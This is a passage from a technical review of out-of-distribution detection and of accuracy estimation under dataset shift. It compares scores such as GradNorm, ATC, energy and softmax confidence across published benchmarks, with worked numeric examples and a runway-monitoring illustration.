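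This check can't detect concept shift, because redefining minibuses changes accuracy but not agreement. It also requires many networks (at least 150 for most of the shifts tested). Because it tests a line across networks, an operator who has fitted a line from GradNorm to accuracy for one network can't use the check to learn whether that line still holds.

### Harmless shifts that look unusual

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. They point out that the series has no definite point at which the images become OOD. A detector that rejected every image at a factor of 2 would discard about four correct predictions for each incorrect one.

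The harm from a shift also depends on the task. In one experiment, *CURE-OOD* trains survival models on CT scans with 2 mm slices and tests them on scans with 2.5 mm slices. It grades the models by concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose risks a model ranks correctly. Concordance barely changed for overall survival, from 0.658 to 0.657, but fell from 0.741 to 0.577 for survival without a regional recurrence of the cancer. The two shifts were about equally hard to detect, with AUROCs of 54% and 52% for the benchmark's own detector. The larger drop is uncertain, though, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, so a test set of 100 patients would contain about six.

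Across all 16 combinations of task and scanner setting, the correlation between how well this detector spotted a shift and how much concordance fell was 0.26, and the rank correlation was 0.05. The 95% interval for the 0.26 correlation is about −0.27 to 0.67, so a moderate relation remains possible.

### Confident errors and poor calibration

An accuracy estimate can be correct despite confident errors. ATC's estimate, for example, is correct when the number of errors above its confidence threshold equals the number of correct predictions below it. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 clear photographs, 30 below the threshold and 20 above, and that 20 correct predictions also fall below. ATC counts the 50 predictions below the threshold as errors, which matches the true number. After a month of grime, the model makes 200 errors on 1,000 photographs, 90 below the threshold and 110 above,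 and 40 correct predictions fall below. ATC now counts 130 errors and estimates an accuracy of 87%, when the true figure is 80%. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate stays correct in a simple artificial problem with two features, but note that it can be too high if one feature covers a narrower range in the test data.

Poor calibration is a more general problem because it affects every image's confidence. The usual remedy is to choose a softmax temperature that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled data from the original distribution. The table gives the MAE, in percentage points, that Garg and colleagues report before and after this step. The ATC columns are for the version that uses entropy.

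| Shift | Average confidence, before | After | ATC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 18.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruption | 24.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, natural | 33.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Entity-30, same subgroups | 28.8 | 14.3 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Entity-30, new subgroups | 44.0 | 26.3 | 15.6 | 10.6 |

Calibrating on the original data makes average confidence a much better estimate of accuracy, but its estimates are still off by 26 points when the test images come from new subgroups. Calibration also makes ATC's estimates worse on corrupted ImageNet images.

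Fitting a line to predict accuracy, as GdScore and GradNorm require, can still leave large errors. Garg and colleagues tested a method that subtracts the drop in average confidence from the known accuracy. On new subgroups of Living-17, its error was 24.4 points. Fitting a line on shifted images of the old subgroups reduced the error to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without a fitted line.

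### Feature size and class proportions

In the earlier fog example, shrinking every feature changed most scores but no predictions. The closest evidence from real images is in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), which compared maximum softmax probability with the largest logit. The largest logit keeps information about feature size that the softmax partly removes.

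Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting one, two, three or all four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 15%. If the wrong prediction were the least confident, the AURC would be about 6%. The table gives AURC in percent for convolutional networks.

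| Test images | Softmax probability | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unshifted | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Wildlife photographs, unshifted | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Entity-13, new subgroups | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with house numbers as new classes | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as new classes | 32.1 | 27.0 |

The largest logit does better when the test set includes very different new classes, but worse when the errors are on known classes. This is only indirect evidence that GradNorm's feature factor could hurt in the same way, because Jaeger and colleagues did not test GradNorm and a logit also depends on the direction of the features.

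A change in class proportions can move a score even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose that every image the classifier calls a car has the features $(10, 0)$, every image it calls a bus has the features $(0, 10)$, and both its confidence and its accuracy are 90% for each group. If a share $s$ of the images are called cars, the averaged gradient with predicted-class targets has two entries of size $s$ and two of size $1-s$. With GdScore's exponent of 0.3, the score is 51 when the two groups are equal and 36 when 90% of the images are called cars. A line fitted on balanced test sets would wrongly indicate a rise in accuracy. (With the L1 norm, the score would be 2 in both cases.)

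### Test sets that mix known and unknown classes

When the photographs include horses as well as vehicles, "accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose that 1,000 photographs show 900 vehicles, 810 of them correctly classified, and 100 horses. Accuracy on the known classes, the vehicles, is 90%. If each horse counts as an error, as Guérin and colleagues propose, accuracy on all the photographs is 81%. If a detector rejects 80 horses and 45 vehicles, including 20 correctly classified vehicles, 875 photographs remain. Of these, 790 are correctly classified, so accuracy on the accepted photographs is 90.3%.

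An accuracy estimator receives no information about which of these figures the operator wants. If the classifier labels the horses as buses with high confidence, their predicted-class gradients are small, and GdScore may stay low even though accuracy by the second definition has dropped by nine points.

Researchers who evaluate detectors on mixed sets also have to decide how to treat misclassified images from known classes. The standard protocol rewards a score for accepting a misclassified image of a bus, because the bus is in-distribution. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving such images out when the aim is to test detection of new classes, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do the same. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but the result is no longer the error rate an operator would see.

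### One score for different kinds of shift

Average GradNorm could fall because images of known classes, such as buses, are blurred, or because the data include sharp images of new classes, such as horses. Jaziri and colleagues studied this ambiguity in several other scores, with CIFAR-10 as the training set. The OOD images included flipped and adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs, butterflies and handwritten digits. Each group's scores differed clearly from those of ordinary test images but overlapped heavily with those of the other groups. The detectors therefore separated ID from OOD images well, but it was much harder to identify which group an image came from, even with a small network trained to do so.

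They also prove that one can't always tell two shifts apart using a single number. If different images get the same score, some of them can become more common and others less common without changing the distribution of scores. Their proof concerns detection, but the same construction works for accuracy. Suppose 100 photographs have an energy of −9 and the classifier is right about 70 of them. The next month's photographs could include 100 with the same energy but more of the kinds the classifier gets wrong, so that it is right about only 40. Unlike in the minibus example, no photograph's correct label has changed. The argument proves that such shifts exist, but not that they are common.

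*CURE-OOD* also explains why some scores ranked inputs in the wrong order on its survival models, which output a logit for each of eight time intervals. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes those logits towards large negative numbers. On unfamiliar scans, the models tend to predict a higher risk, and the logits are closer to zero. The energy score treats larger logits as a sign of familiarity, so it tends to rate the unfamiliar scans as more familiar. For overall survival, the energy score's average AUROC was 41%, below the 50% expected by chance.

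The benchmark's alternative, HazardDev, reached 59%. It adds up, over time, the differences between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk. The paper presents this as a measure of deviation from the training population, but the formula keeps the signs of the differences. It therefore ranks patients by their total predicted risk, and a patient with a poor prognosis gets a high OOD score even on an ordinary scan.

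Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best family of scores depends on the network and the severity of the shift. Scores computed from the softmax probabilities were best at detecting errors on unshifted images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit worked best for near-OOD images, while scores based on where the features lie relative to class centres or decision boundaries became more competitive for more distant images. On transformers, scores based on the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions did well at every distance.

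One study used a new network's degree of neural collapse to predict a shortlist of scores that would work well for it, without any OOD data. The predictor's error was the performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available. When the predictor was transferred from one convolutional design to another, this gap was 55% to 80% smaller than with the best single fixed score. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, however, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size.

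### Does an OOD score pick out the mistakes?

For single inputs, an OOD score tracks accuracy to the extent that the detector rejects the images the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, which accepts every ID image and rejects every OOD image, on 27 OOD sets with two networks for each. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it accepts every ID image that the classifier gets wrong. It caught fewer errors under covariate shift and adversarial attack, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

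The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of 10,000 vehicles wrong. If the stream also contains 10,000 horses, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. With 100 horses, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%. Benchmarks with large OOD sets can therefore make detection look much more useful for catching errors than it would be at the roadside.

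Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, which ranked differently for OOD detection than for finding errors. The detector that draws boxes around the training features was clearly the most cautious when judged on errors, but not when judged on OOD images.

The larger study by Jaeger and colleagues similarly found that no method from the literature beat softmax-based baselines across the full range of shifts. OOD detection methods were better mainly when the new classes were very different from the known ones. On a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than maximum softmax probability for new subgroups of known classes (an AURC of 15.8% against 7.0%), but slightly better with CIFAR-10 images as new classes (21.9% against 23.8%).

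They also found that rounding puts the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. With standard 32-bit numbers, many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. On a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published gains over softmax confidence on transformers may therefore come partly from rounding.

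### What should OOD detection measure?

Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is only a stand-in for finding a model's errors, and that researchers should evaluate monitors on errors directly, since their test sets have labels. They call the task of detecting errors out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same definition and notes that it avoids the ambiguity about what counts as OOD. Targeting errors also affects how to build a monitor. Guérin and colleagues found that fitting a box-based monitor without the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

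Li and colleagues go further and argue that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information to detect new ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, to find the best result any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with their largest model, more than 5% error remained. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

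The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Adding an "anything else" class worked when the new objects resembled the examples used to train that class. A network trained on "keyboard", "porcupine" and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last, recognised bottles as unknown but did poorly on hamsters. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give a uniform output on a set of OOD images, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

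Some of what Li and colleagues count as failure is useful for estimating accuracy. Classifiers make uncertain predictions on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores separate these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Giving an ambiguous photograph a low score is reasonable for predicting mistakes, even though it is an error in OOD detection because the photograph is in-distribution. They also report that a language model accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset it was not trained on. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of the accepted predictions may be correct.

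Researchers have defended separate OOD detection in several ways. Jaeger and colleagues accept it where there is no classification task, as in searching unlabelled data for anomalies. Jaziri and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the kind of shift. An operator might clean up noisy images, discard irrelevant ones or retrain the model on new classes, but can't tell which to do from an error detector alone.

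The fullest defence is in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Joris Guérin, who also co-wrote the earlier critique. Dario and colleagues keep OOD detection as a separate task but restrict it to methods that use only the input and related sensor data. They argue that an anomaly in a network's features or outputs could come from unusual data or from the network processing ordinary data incorrectly, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes.

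A system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, for example, can use three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles against the conditions the system was designed for. The second measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags values that were rare in training. The third runs after the network and compares the network's internal features with those of correct detections. Fog doesn't change the position readings, so the first monitor can't detect it, but the second might.

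Four such measurements would hardly be enough to identify a horse in a well-lit image. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that detecting new classes requires a method that can interpret an image's content, which means adding another model with its own weaknesses.

Their division also reclassifies most scores developed for OOD detection. They count the energy score and maximum softmax probability as error monitors, and say researchers should always judge such monitors by whether the network's predictions are correct. The same rule would cover GradNorm, since it uses the network's features and outputs. Its AUROC on new classes would then matter less than whether it ranks wrong predictions below right ones. Neither Guérin and colleagues nor Jaeger and colleagues tested this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did, and on transformers GradNorm was never in the top group for finding misclassified images.
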